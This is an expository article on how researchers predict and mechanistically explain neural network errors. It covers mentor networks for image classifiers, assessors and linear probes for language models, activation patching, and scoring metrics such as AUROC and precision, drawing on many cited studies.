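# Explaining why neural networks make errors: error prediction and mechanistic explanation

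## What counts as an error, a prediction and an explanation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training gradually adjusts, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. When a network gives a wrong answer, there is usually no faulty line of code to find. Some researchers therefore build error predictors, which are models or scores that estimate whether a network's answer to a given input is wrong. Others work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, and look for the parts that produced the wrong answer. A team can build an accurate error predictor and still learn almost nothing about those parts.

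In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced some internal parts of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open language model from Meta, with more readable substitutes. They then asked the model to evaluate (7\*((5+9)+7)) step by step. It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 to get 98, added the last 7, and answered 105. It should have added the last 7 before multiplying, which gives 7 times 21, or 147.

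A good error predictor predicts whether the model will get an expression wrong. Predicting which wrong answer it will give, such as 105 rather than 98 or 133, takes something closer to an imitation of the network. In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2025) train a single predictor to do both for image classifiers. One of its outputs imitates the scores that the classifier gives to each possible label, and the other estimates whether the classifier is right.

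That still leaves open what inside the model produces 105. Because 105 is the correct value of a different expression, ((7\*(5+9))+7), anyone who sees the answer can guess that the model misplaced a bracket, but that guess only describes the answer. The network may have represented the brackets too weakly, or it may have represented them well enough but a strong tendency to multiply overrode that information. A mechanistic explanation identifies which parts of a network produce an output and how they act together, so it would have to determine which of these happened. Philosophers disagree about what else an explanation must provide. In this case, Zhao and colleagues traced the early multiplication to one internal unit, and switching that unit off gave 147.

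### Wrong by what standard?

An output is an error only relative to a standard of correctness. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) write f(x) for the network's answer to an input x and Ω(x) for the right answer. The network makes an error on x when f(x) ≠ Ω(x). A perfect error predictor would output 1 on exactly those inputs and 0 on all others. This hypothetical predictor is called an oracle, though some authors, including Han and Zhang, use the word for a strong real one.

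In practice Ω is an answer key written by people, and answer keys contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the 2,500 questions in another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. After the repairs, the accuracy of eight leading models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the items whose question or key had been wrong. Some of that gain may come from the repair procedure, since the checkers consulted models' own attempts, but experts made the final decisions. A predictor fitted to the old labels would have learned, in part, to predict the exam writers' mistakes.

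The standard can also be ambiguous. For example, it is unclear whether the step "98 + 7 = 105" is an error when the sum is correct but doesn't help solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues report that when four of them labelled about 700 reasoning steps by hand, they agreed on 87.3% of the steps, but agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect). Most disputes concerned steps that came after a first mistake, so the team discarded everything after the first wrong step in each solution.

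The standard for judging an output may also depend on information missing from the network's input. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) describe a contract clause that obliges a distributor to report misuse of "the Trademarks". Read alone, the clause seems to cover a lookalike name that Exhibit A does not list. But the contract elsewhere restricts "Trademarks" to the names in Exhibit A, so the distributor does not have to report the lookalike. A reply can therefore fit the passage the model was given and still be wrong under the whole document.

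If a network answers only yes or no, an oracle that perfectly predicts its errors would be enough to solve the task completely, because flipping the network's answer whenever the oracle signals an error always gives the correct answer. No amount of knowledge about the network alone could provide that solution. With more than two possible answers, the oracle reveals less, but it still provides some information about the correct answer.

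*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about estimating a classifier's overall accuracy on a new kind of data without the right answers. Without further assumptions, this is as hard as finding the best possible classifier. Suppose a diagnostic system starts to receive more scans with a certain shadow. The clinic may be seeing different patients, while a given scan is as likely to indicate the disease as before, or the disease may have become more common, so that the same scan is now more likely to indicate it. The scans can look identical in both cases while the error rate differs. Perfectly predicting errors case by case is at least as hard, because counting the predicted errors would give the overall accuracy. The paper's own method assumes that a confidence threshold fitted on old data still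 works on new data, and its estimates came two to four times closer to the true accuracy than those of earlier methods. The result means that every error predictor relies on an answer key, past errors, or an assumption about how the new inputs resemble the old.

Wu and Xiao used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and an answer key to predict which of 456 questions much larger models would get wrong. Their risk score for each question was one minus the probability that the small model assigned to the keyed answer. In a random pair of one question that DeepSeek V4 Flash missed and one that it got right, the missed question had the higher risk score 85% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-6-astra the figure was 81%. When they instead used the small model's uncertainty, which needs no key, the figures on questions about redefined everyday words were 54% and 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.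 These figures are not strictly comparable with the keyed ones, which cover all the questions. The keyed score also worked on words with their ordinary meaning, so it mostly measures how hard a question is. It predicts a larger model's errors fairly well without using any information about that model.

### Familiar, unfamiliar and tampered inputs

Researchers often sort errors by the kind of input that leads to them. In-domain errors, which occur on inputs of the same kind as the training data, are common. The ResNet50 classifier that Han and Zhang study misclassifies 24% of ordinary test images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 object classes. Out-of-distribution errors occur on inputs of a different kind, which Han and Zhang produce by adding speckle noise, blur, spatter or excess colour. Adversarial errors occur on images that someone has changed in a way computed to make the network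 fail. Most of Han and Zhang's attacks can change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, which a person would hardly notice.

Guérin and colleagues argue at length against treating "unfamiliar" as a stand-in for "wrong", and they seem right. When they brightened test photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. Nobody can say at which step the images became unfamiliar, and most answers were still correct after the first. Even a sharp boundary wouldn't help much, because the network recognised one cat at the brightest setting and mistook an unaltered frog for a ship. Unfamiliarity guarantees an error only when the right answer isn't among the network's options. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. It may well recognise an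 ape of a breed it has never seen, but it is bound to fail on a meerkat.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are even further from predicting errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many of them detect only whether an input produces unusual internal activations or unconfident predictions. An input from a source quite unlike the training data can produce neither, so these detectors can miss it.

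The early multiplication is probably in-domain. Nobody tampered with the expression, and training data drawn from a large part of the web presumably includes many nested brackets.

### Inside the network

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes on another, and the numbers it computes for a particular input are activations. A neuron is a single unit that holds one of them. Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain two sorts of component: attention heads, which carry information from one word's position in the text to another's, and blocks of neurons called MLPs, which work on each position separately. (Strictly, transformers read tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

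Heads and MLPs do not replace what came before. They read from a running sum, the residual stream, and add their output to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the last layer holds

final sum = initial numbers for the word + all head outputs + all MLP outputs.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. Because the components' outputs are added together, a researcher tracing an error can ask how much each one contributed. The last step turns the sum into logits, one score for every possible next word, and then turns the logits into probabilities. A word with logit z gets a probability of e^z divided by the total of e^z over all words. In the arithmetic example, the error occurred at the first word of the second step, which was "Multiply" in the failed run and "Add" in the corrected run. The difference between the logits of those two words is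 a natural quantity to measure.

The top probability is also the error predictor that takes the least computation, with a low value serving as a warning of a possible error. In a large comparison on image classifiers, Jaeger and colleagues found that none of the more elaborate methods beat it overall.

Heads and neurons are components of the network. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that stands for a recognisable property, such as "multiplication comes next". One neuron can take part in several features, so features need not correspond one-to-one with neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* rightly treats features as hypotheses about which variables a model uses. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers propose as the part that performs a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call a subset a circuit if it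 recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. Many subsets pass this loose test, so finding one circuit for a task does not show that it is the only one. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models for one copying task, varying only how common the words were, and got visibly different circuits that performed the same computation.

Researchers test whether a component matters by intervening on it. Ablation removes the component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on some other input. Activation patching is more targeted and copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, suppose a model correctly begins its second step with "Add" on (3\*((5+9)+7)) but wrongly begins it with "Multiply" on another expression. Researchers store the activations from the successful run, then rerun the failing case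 with one of them copied in. If "Multiply" changes to "Add", that activation was sufficient to repair the step. Copying an activation from the failing run into the successful one tests whether the activation it replaces was necessary for the correct step.

The results depend on choices that papers often leave unstated. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the output measure and the set of inputs that supplies the replacements. It also cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that a patch can change behaviour by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. In that case, the patch's success is little evidence of how the network works without it.

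### Scoring an error predictor

Suppose a network gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and an error predictor flags 40 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The predictor judged 895 of the 1,000 answers correctly, or 89.5%, but a predictor that never flags anything would score 95%. Balanced accuracy instead averages the success rates on wrong and right answers. Here those are 40/50 = 80% on wrong answers and 855/950 = 90% on right ones, so the balanced accuracy is 85%, while the predictor that never flags anything scores 50%. Han and Zhang score their predictors this way.

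Anyone acting on the flags also needs to know the precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Here it is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. The other 70% of flags are false alarms, even though the predictor has 85% balanced accuracy, because right answers far outnumber wrong ones. Precision falls further as errors become rarer. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps in Zhao and colleagues' data are wrong. At that rate, a predictor that still flags 80% of errors and leaves 90% of right answers unflagged has a precision of about 9%.

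Most predictors give a graded score and let the user choose the cut-off. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The percentages for pairs of questions in Wu and Xiao's experiment were AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.81. If a predictor only flags answers or leaves them unflagged, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, with ties counted as half, so the predictor in the table also has an AUROC of 0.85.

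AUROC has the same weakness, because it can be high even when precision is low. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives a simulated case with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision, which summarises precision over all cut-offs, of only 0.32. Real predictors show the gap too. On arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.92, but the area under the curve of precision against errors caught was 0.29. That is well above the 0.01 or so expected from guessing, but to catch 95% of the errors, their predictor must also flag 37% of the correct steps. In 1,000 steps, it would catch about 11 errors and raise about 366 false alarms.

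Jaeger and colleagues describe another problem with comparing predictors. Some methods alter the network to improve its confidence scores, which also changes the set of errors to be detected. A method that makes the network worse may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises its AUROC. They recommend measuring the error rate among the answers that remain after filtering, averaged over all cut-offs, so that damage to the network counts against the method. In the table, discarding the 135 flagged answers leaves 865, of which 10 are wrong. This lowers the error rate from 5% to 1.2% but also discards 95 correct answers.

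## Predicting errors with a second network

One way to predict a network's errors is to train a second network to distinguish cases the first got right from cases it got wrong. Han and Zhang do this for image classifiers, calling the predictor a mentor and the classifier a mentee. The classifier is frozen, meaning that its parameters stay fixed throughout. Once trained, the mentor receives only the image, not the classifier's answer or activations.

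### How a mentor learns

Each mentor starts as a network that can already recognise ImageNet images, either a ResNet50 or a vision transformer (ViT), which reads an image as a sequence of patches. Two small networks then take its features as input, one for each of the two outputs described earlier. For the imitation of the classifier, if p_k is the classifier's probability for label k and m_k is the mentor's version of it, the loss (the number that training tries to lower) is

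L_d = Σ p_k log(p_k / m_k),

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The second network outputs c, the estimated probability that the classifier is right. Its loss L_r is −log c if the classifier was right and −log(1 − c) if it was wrong. A mentor that puts c at 0.9 therefore has a loss of 0.11 on a right answer and 2.30 on a wrong one.

Training minimises a mixture of the two:

L = αL_r + (1 − α)L_d, with α = (n/N)^q.

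Here n counts passes through the training images and N is the total, 30. The weight shifts from imitation to error prediction as training goes on, and q sets how fast. For ResNet50 mentors on ImageNet, q is 3, so α is still only 0.125 halfway through. For ViT mentors on ImageNet, q is 0.1 and α reaches 0.79 by the third pass, so these mentors train almost entirely on error prediction. Imitation helped a little in a test with ResNet50 mentors, raising accuracy from 59.3% to 64.9% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but only from 61.8% to 63.1% on ImageNet.

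Han and Zhang trained most mentors on a single source of errors and tested them on nine: ordinary images, four kinds of corruption and four kinds of attack. They used 70% of the original images for training and kept the rest for testing. In each training batch, half of the images were ones the classifier got wrong. They scored each test set by balanced accuracy and averaged the scores. Every image in a set had the same treatment, so a mentor that only recognised attacked images would score 50%.

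Mentors trained on attacked images did best. On CIFAR-10, a ViT mentor trained on one attack, PIFGSM, averaged 74.3% over all nine sources, and training on all nine raised this only to 78.4%. But the attack had to be weak. When it could change each pixel by 8/255 of its range instead of 1/255, the mentor's accuracy fell to 49.7%, no better than guessing. Han and Zhang think that slightly altered images are useful because they lie near the classifier's decision boundary, where its predicted label changes. Strong attacks may also work less well because they make the classifier wrong nearly every time, which leaves the mentor few correct answers to learn from.

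### SuperMentor and plain confidence

SuperMentor, Han and Zhang's strongest mentor, is a ViT trained on the weak PIFGSM attack, which combines the choices that worked best. With ResNet50 as the classifier, it averages 70.4% on ImageNet. The best alternative, a network trained on errors from ordinary images with a specially shaped loss, gets 66.7%. Flagging every answer whose top probability is 0.7 or less gets 65.1%, and random guessing gets about 50%.

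The average hides a split between kinds of image:

| Test images | SuperMentor | Plain confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Speckle noise | 69.2% | 71.6% |
| Blur | 65.6% | 70.7% |
| Spatter | 71.1% | 73.9% |
| Excess colour | 69.9% | 76.5% |
| CW attack | 67.4% | 70.0% |
| PGD attack | 73.1% | 50.3% |
| Jitter attack | 70.3% | 50.4% |
| PIFGSM attack | 75.4% | 53.6% |

Plain confidence, meaning the network's top probability, beats SuperMentor in six of the nine rows. SuperMentor's lead comes entirely from three attacks, one of which it was trained on. The overall figures match an equal weighting of 25 test sets rather than nine, because most corruptions and attacks appear at three strengths. Twelve of those sets contain attacked images, and only one contains ordinary images. Without the attacks, plain confidence would average 73.5% and SuperMentor 69.3%. Someone who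 doesn't expect attacks would do better to use plain confidence, as the comparison by Jaeger and colleagues would suggest.

Confidence probably fails to predict errors under PGD because the attack keeps pushing the image in the direction that makes the classifier more wrong, which can leave it confidently wrong. CW looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so it tends to stop just past the decision boundary, where confidence is still low. The attacks targeted only the classifier, which gives SuperMentor an advantage. An attacker who knew about SuperMentor could try to fool both networks at once, but these experiments don't include that case.

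On ordinary images, SuperMentor sometimes predicts errors more accurately than plain confidence does. For a classifier that sorts colorectal tissue into nine types, SuperMentor reached 88.5%, compared with 72.5% for confidence at the best of three cut-offs. But SuperMentor's accuracy fell to 56.9% when the images had excess colour.

### Hard images or one network's failures?

Han and Zhang also tested 324 mentors on a classifier other than the one whose errors they were trained on. Mentors trained on ResNet50's errors predicted a ViT's errors, and vice versa, and most did nearly as well as on their original classifier. Han and Zhang conclude that the two classifiers make similar errors. This result is useful for anyone who wants a reusable predictor, but it weakens the case that a mentor reveals how a particular network fails, because a mentor could do this well just by learning which images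 are hard for such networks.

*Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) gives independent evidence that ImageNet contains many such images. It compared eleven networks chosen for their radically different designs and training. For 46.0% of the images, at least ten of the eleven networks were right, and for another 11.5%, at least ten were wrong, even after the removal of mislabelled images. Only the remaining 42.5% were useful for distinguishing two networks. On images of intermediate difficulty alone, many pairs of networks agreed on their errors little more than chance would predict.

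People can spot the hard images too. Shown one image that the networks always got right and one that they always got wrong, volunteers with no training in machine learning picked the easier one 81.4% of the time. They knew nothing about the insides of any network. (This isn't comparable with SuperMentor's score, since the volunteers saw only extreme cases.)

Counts in Han and Zhang's appendix allow a more direct test. SuperMentor learned from ResNet50's errors alone. Among ordinary test images, it flagged 78.7% of the 2,225 that both classifiers got wrong and 78.0% of the 1,352 that only ResNet50 got wrong. It also flagged 76.5% of the 561 that only the ViT got wrong. (This takes "accuracy" on a set of errors to mean the share flagged, which fits the other results.)

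ResNet50 got those 561 images right, so every one of those flags is a false alarm about ResNet50. SuperMentor's balanced accuracy implies that it falsely flags about 32% of ResNet50's right answers overall, but the rate is more than twice that where the ViT fails. If SuperMentor had learned much that was specific to ResNet50, it would flag ResNet50's errors far more often than the ViT's, but it flags both at nearly the same rate. On the four kinds of corrupted image, the two rates are also within five percentage points of each other.

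The inference mostly holds, but an image that is hard for both networks need not be hard in itself. ResNet50 and the ViT learned from the same photographs and may have learned the same misleading patterns from them. Shared training data can't be the whole explanation, though, because the eleven networks in the earlier comparison included OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

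### Decision boundaries and attention maps

Han and Zhang make the stronger claim that training mentors on attacked images gives them a deeper understanding of the classifier's decision boundary. To support this, they slightly changed the mentors' weights and measured how fast their accuracy fell. It fell more slowly for mentors trained on attacks. But this test measures the mentor's robustness, and it involves the classifier's boundary only through the labels the mentor was trained to predict.

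A better test would use the mentor's imitation of the classifier to find a small change to the input that should alter ResNet50's answer but not the ViT's, and then try it on both networks. Success would be evidence that the mentor had captured ResNet50's decision boundary. It would not show how ResNet50 computes that boundary, because two networks could give every input the same label through different computations.

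The other support comes from attention maps, which are heat maps showing which parts of an image correspond to the main pattern of activations in one late layer. In one example, a ViT classifier correctly labels a photograph of a baseball, but its map is brightest on the background. After an attack, the classifier mislabels the image. SuperMentor's map highlights the ball's stitching both before and after the attack. Han and Zhang take this to show that the mentor can identify weaknesses in the classifier.

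It's hard to see how SuperMentor's map explains the classifier's error. What may be a clue to the classifier's weakness comes from the classifier's own map, which can be made without a mentor. SuperMentor's map shows where SuperMentor's activations are strong. If the classifier failed because it relied on the background, SuperMentor's strong activations on the stitching don't identify the cause.

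A bright region also doesn't show that the classifier used it. Testing that would require moving the ball to a different background and checking whether the label changed. Han and Zhang had suitable images, from a collection that places objects on swapped backgrounds, but they used them only to score SuperMentor, which got about 70% to 71%. Researchers can use the maps to form guesses about the classifier, but a few selected images aren't enough to tell how often those guesses would be right.

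### Predicting a language model's errors from outside

For language models, the usual name for such a predictor is an assessor. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, define it as a model that estimates

R̂(r | π, μ) ≈ Pr(R(π, μ) = r),

where π describes an AI system, μ is a particular problem and R(π, μ) is the system's score on it. If the score is simply right or wrong, the assessor gives the probability that this system will get this problem right. It learns from past test results and can give its estimate before the system answers.

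Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built assessors for 15 language models. They had another language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning a question demands, how much knowledge of a field it demands, and how unusual it is. The assessors' only inputs were these ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. Their average AUROC was 0.84 on test questions from the same benchmarks as the training questions, and 0.75 on test questions from other benchmarks.

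A fine-tuned language model that read the full text of each question also got 0.84 on familiar benchmarks, but fell further on new ones, to 0.69. An assessor that needed less compute and used the average meaning of a question's words fell to 0.48 on the new benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) found a similar decline outside familiar data for assessors that predict a new language model's errors from its results on a few reference questions.

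Zhou and colleagues say that their scales allow causal explanation as well as prediction. Suppose a model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales and a question demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model should fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. This explanation is more useful than a risk score alone because it also identifies which change to the question should let the model succeed. But none of the 18 scales describes anything inside the model. The ability levels come from the model's record of right and wrong answers, so saying that it failed because its reasoning ability is 2 largely means that it tends to fail questions like this one.

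Tešić and colleagues are wary even of inferring abilities from an ordinary assessor, because its learned weights depend on which tasks the test included. They prefer a statistical model built on the assumption that success becomes more likely the more ability exceeds demand. Its ability estimates are more stable, but they still come from behaviour.

A predictor can do better if it also reads the answer. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on right and wrong answers from eight language models. On MMLU, a broad exam, it predicted the errors of Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a version trained on Llama's answers alone. It also beat a specialised predictor on Phi-3-mini, a model whose answers it had not been trained on.

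In a version of the predictor given only the question and the chosen option, hiding the name of the model that answered lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, so which model answered evidently matters little. Much of the predictor's performance seems to come from using knowledge of the subject to check whether the answer is correct.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that a language model is no better than other models at predicting its own errors. They trained two large models to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama 3 70B would answer correctly. Llama's own predictions were 77.6% accurate, and Qwen2.5-72B's were 78.2% accurate. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama answers 78.3% of the exam questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would be about as accurate.

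Shared difficulty also makes such tests harder to interpret, as it does for images. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On questions that only one model got right, classifiers trained on a model's own activations had a small advantage for facts and none for mathematics.

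### Signals from the model's reading and its self-reports

Two other methods use information from the model whose errors they predict. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) use the probabilities that a language model gives to the words of a question before it answers. Their basic measure is surprisal, −log₂ P(word | earlier words), so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. They combine surprisal with measures such as entropy, the model's uncertainty about each next word, and train a small classifier to predict errors on idioms, metaphors and cases like "Washington" for the US government.

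The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of errors caught, which is high whenever errors are common and the predictor flags everything. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, three different baselines all score exactly 98.9% on one dataset, which suggests that they flag everything. The results for larger models are more informative because those models make fewer errors. With Qwen2.5-14B, all three baselines score zero on four of the five datasets. The new measures, taken over whole sentences, raise this to between 6% and 34% with the better classifier. Taking them around the figurative phrase gives 12% to 40%.

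This has some value, and it uses information about how the particular model processes the question, which a question-only assessor lacks. Mi and colleagues also claim that the model misreads the input from the outset, which surprisal can't establish. An unusual phrase may be both surprising and hard to interpret without the surprise contributing to the wrong answer.

The other method is to ask the model to rate itself. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 language models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven measures, including confidence, effort, ability, understanding and pleasantness. Effort and ability usually predicted errors better than confidence did. For most models, the best rating beat confidence, by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC depending on the group of models and the difficulty of the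 tasks. Choosing the best rating after seeing the results inflates these figures somewhat. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked best on recall.

A high effort rating may reflect something like an internal struggle, but a model could also have learned from text which sorts of problem people find laborious. Two findings give a little support to the first explanation. Larger models report less effort on the same tasks, and the rating still predicts errors after controlling for the length of the question and answer and for an outside estimate of difficulty. Bhattacharyya and colleagues sensibly take no position on what produces the ratings. Because a rating is itself an output of the model, it needs a mechanistic explanation as much as the answer does.

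### Abstaining and passing cases on

A predictor can be useful without explaining why errors happen. Its most direct use is to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Xiao and colleagues set a limit of 5% wrong among the answers given. Within that limit, Llama 3 70B could answer 30% more questions when they used their general predictor to decide which answers to withhold than when they used the model's own confidence.

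A model can also decide for itself whether to answer. On a set of hard tasks, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, 32.2% of the answers it gave were right, and this rose to 41.5% when it first rated its confidence, effort and ability. Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.2%. Its ratings carried information about its errors, but it rarely declined when it should have.

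Another use is to send risky cases to a person. Of 1,000 ordinary ImageNet images, ResNet50 gets about 239 wrong. At the rates worked out above, SuperMentor would flag 187 of those errors, along with 242 right answers. If a person checked these 429 images and always got them right, 52 errors would remain among the other 571 answers. ResNet50's error rate on the images left to it would then be 9%, compared with 24% on all 1,000. That is a large gain, but the person would have to check 43% of the images.

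Zhou and colleagues suggest using assessors to choose which model should handle a question. For this use, it matters a good deal whether a predictor has learned general difficulty or one network's weaknesses. If the images that SuperMentor flags went to the ViT instead of a person, the ViT would correct 1,055 of ResNet50's errors on the 15,000 ordinary test images but get 429 images wrong that ResNet50 had right. The combined error rate would be 19.7%, compared with 18.6% for using the ViT on every image without a predictor.

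## Predicting errors from a network's internal activity

The predictors described so far use a question, an answer, or the probabilities and ratings that a model outputs. Someone who runs the model on their own computers can also record its activations and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict errors from them. An accurate probe is not necessarily part of an explanation, even though its input comes from inside the network.

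### How to build a probe

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, gave four small open language models questions with known answers, let them reply freely, and labelled each reply right or wrong. For each reply they recorded h, the list of activations at one layer and one token. A linear probe turns that list into an estimated probability of error:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

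Here w·h multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, b is a learned constant, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts only w and b, with the same loss as for a mentor's error estimate. The language model itself doesn't change. Researchers then pick the best layer on one set of held-out answers and measure the AUROC on another. (Orgad and colleagues' probes estimate the probability of a right answer, which only reverses the signs.)

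A probe can predict errors from activations that the network does not use. Suppose a network answers 100 geography questions and gets 10 wrong, then answers 100 sport questions and gets 60 wrong. One of its activations, t, is 1 for sport and 0 for geography, and every later connection from t has a weight of zero. A probe that relies only on t ranks every sport answer as riskier than every geography answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.77. Setting t to zero would reduce the probe to guessing without changing any of the network's answers. Testing the probe within each topic is an easy way to catch the problem, because it would do no better than guessing on sport questions alone or geography questions alone.

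Response length can mislead in the same way. In one dataset analysed in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of responses containing a hallucination (a false or unsupported statement presented as fact) rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. If the share rises in equal steps between those fifths, predicting hallucinations from a response's fifth alone gives an AUROC of about 0.74. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that length alone often matches or beats more elaborate hallucination detectors. A probe that performs only as well as a length-based rule may have learned nothing beyond length.

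### Accuracy, and what happens on a new task

Orgad and colleagues found that how well a probe predicts errors depends a lot on which token it uses. Probes did best on the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, rather than on the end of the reply. The table gives AUROCs for two of their models on factual trivia (TriviaQA), on working out whom a pronoun refers to (Winobias), and on mathematics. The last column gives the best score they got from the model's outputs alone, including its own judgement of its answer.

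| Model and task | Probe at end of question | Probe at answer | Best output-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B, pronouns | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronouns | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The probe at the answer performs better in every row, sometimes by a wide margin. But the probe at the end of the question, before there is any answer, achieves between about half and four-fifths of the other probe's gain over guessing. That much of the gain could come from how hard the question is for the model, which an assessor can estimate from outside the model. The rest seems to depend on the particular answer.

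Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. They counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, to allow for signals that reverse between tasks, so no score could fall below 0.5. Most scores were above 0.5, but under this rule that is weak evidence of a general signal of truth. Someone using the probe on a new task also wouldn't know whether a high output meant a correct answer or an error. When Orgad and colleagues subtracted the score of a simple measure based on logits, little of the transfer was left, and it was mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall.

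They conclude that language models encode truthfulness in several skill-specific ways. That may be right, but *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had already raised a more mundane possibility, that a probe trained on one or a few datasets may fit quirks of those datasets. Both explanations predict poor transfer to other datasets. Tasks that need similar skills probably share quirks too, so better transfer between them would also fit both explanations.

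Later results are just as uneven. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested probes on three datasets against a baseline that always guesses the more common label. A Llama probe beat the baseline by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on and by 15.2 on the others. Gemma and Qwen probes also beat the baseline on their training datasets, but on average did worse than it on the others. Transfer therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and one success doesn't establish that probes will transfer in other cases.

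In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), the truthfulness signal depended on the question for some answers and on the answer itself for others, which is one reason a single probe might not be enough. The study separated the two kinds of answers by blocking the flow of information inside models. A classifier could then distinguish them from the activations with 75% to 93% accuracy. However, the question-dependent kind was more common for well-known people and things, so the classifier may partly be detecting fame.

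Some probes use the activations of a model that didn't write the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) feeds responses to a separate "observer" model and trains the probe on the observer's activations. Probes trained on one collection of responses and tested on another reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, but only 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, even though the training collection contained summaries. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's activations, using only code written by GPT-4o. The probe could detect hallucinations in ordinary text, but its probabilities were much less reliable there.

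These observer probes are useful, and they also show that a probe can predict errors well from activations that did not contribute to them. The observer's activations can't have caused an error that another model had already made.

Orgad and colleagues also used probes to predict kinds of error. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Probes were good at identifying questions on which the model gave many different answers (AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at identifying those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). Finding a mechanism would be most worthwhile for these repeated errors, because something in the network produces them reliably.

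### Detecting a failure and warning of it

An AUROC also doesn't measure when an alarm goes off. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied language models that get stuck repeating themselves until they reach a limit of 4,096 tokens. They sampled responses from three open models, ten for each of 3,630 prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and people checked the test cases. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5% of the healthy responses in a validation set would raise an alarm.

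One baseline for comparison flags the last token of any response that reaches the token limit. Every looping response reaches the limit and very few healthy ones do, so the rule has an almost perfect AUROC. But it is useless as a warning, because by then the loop has used all the available tokens.

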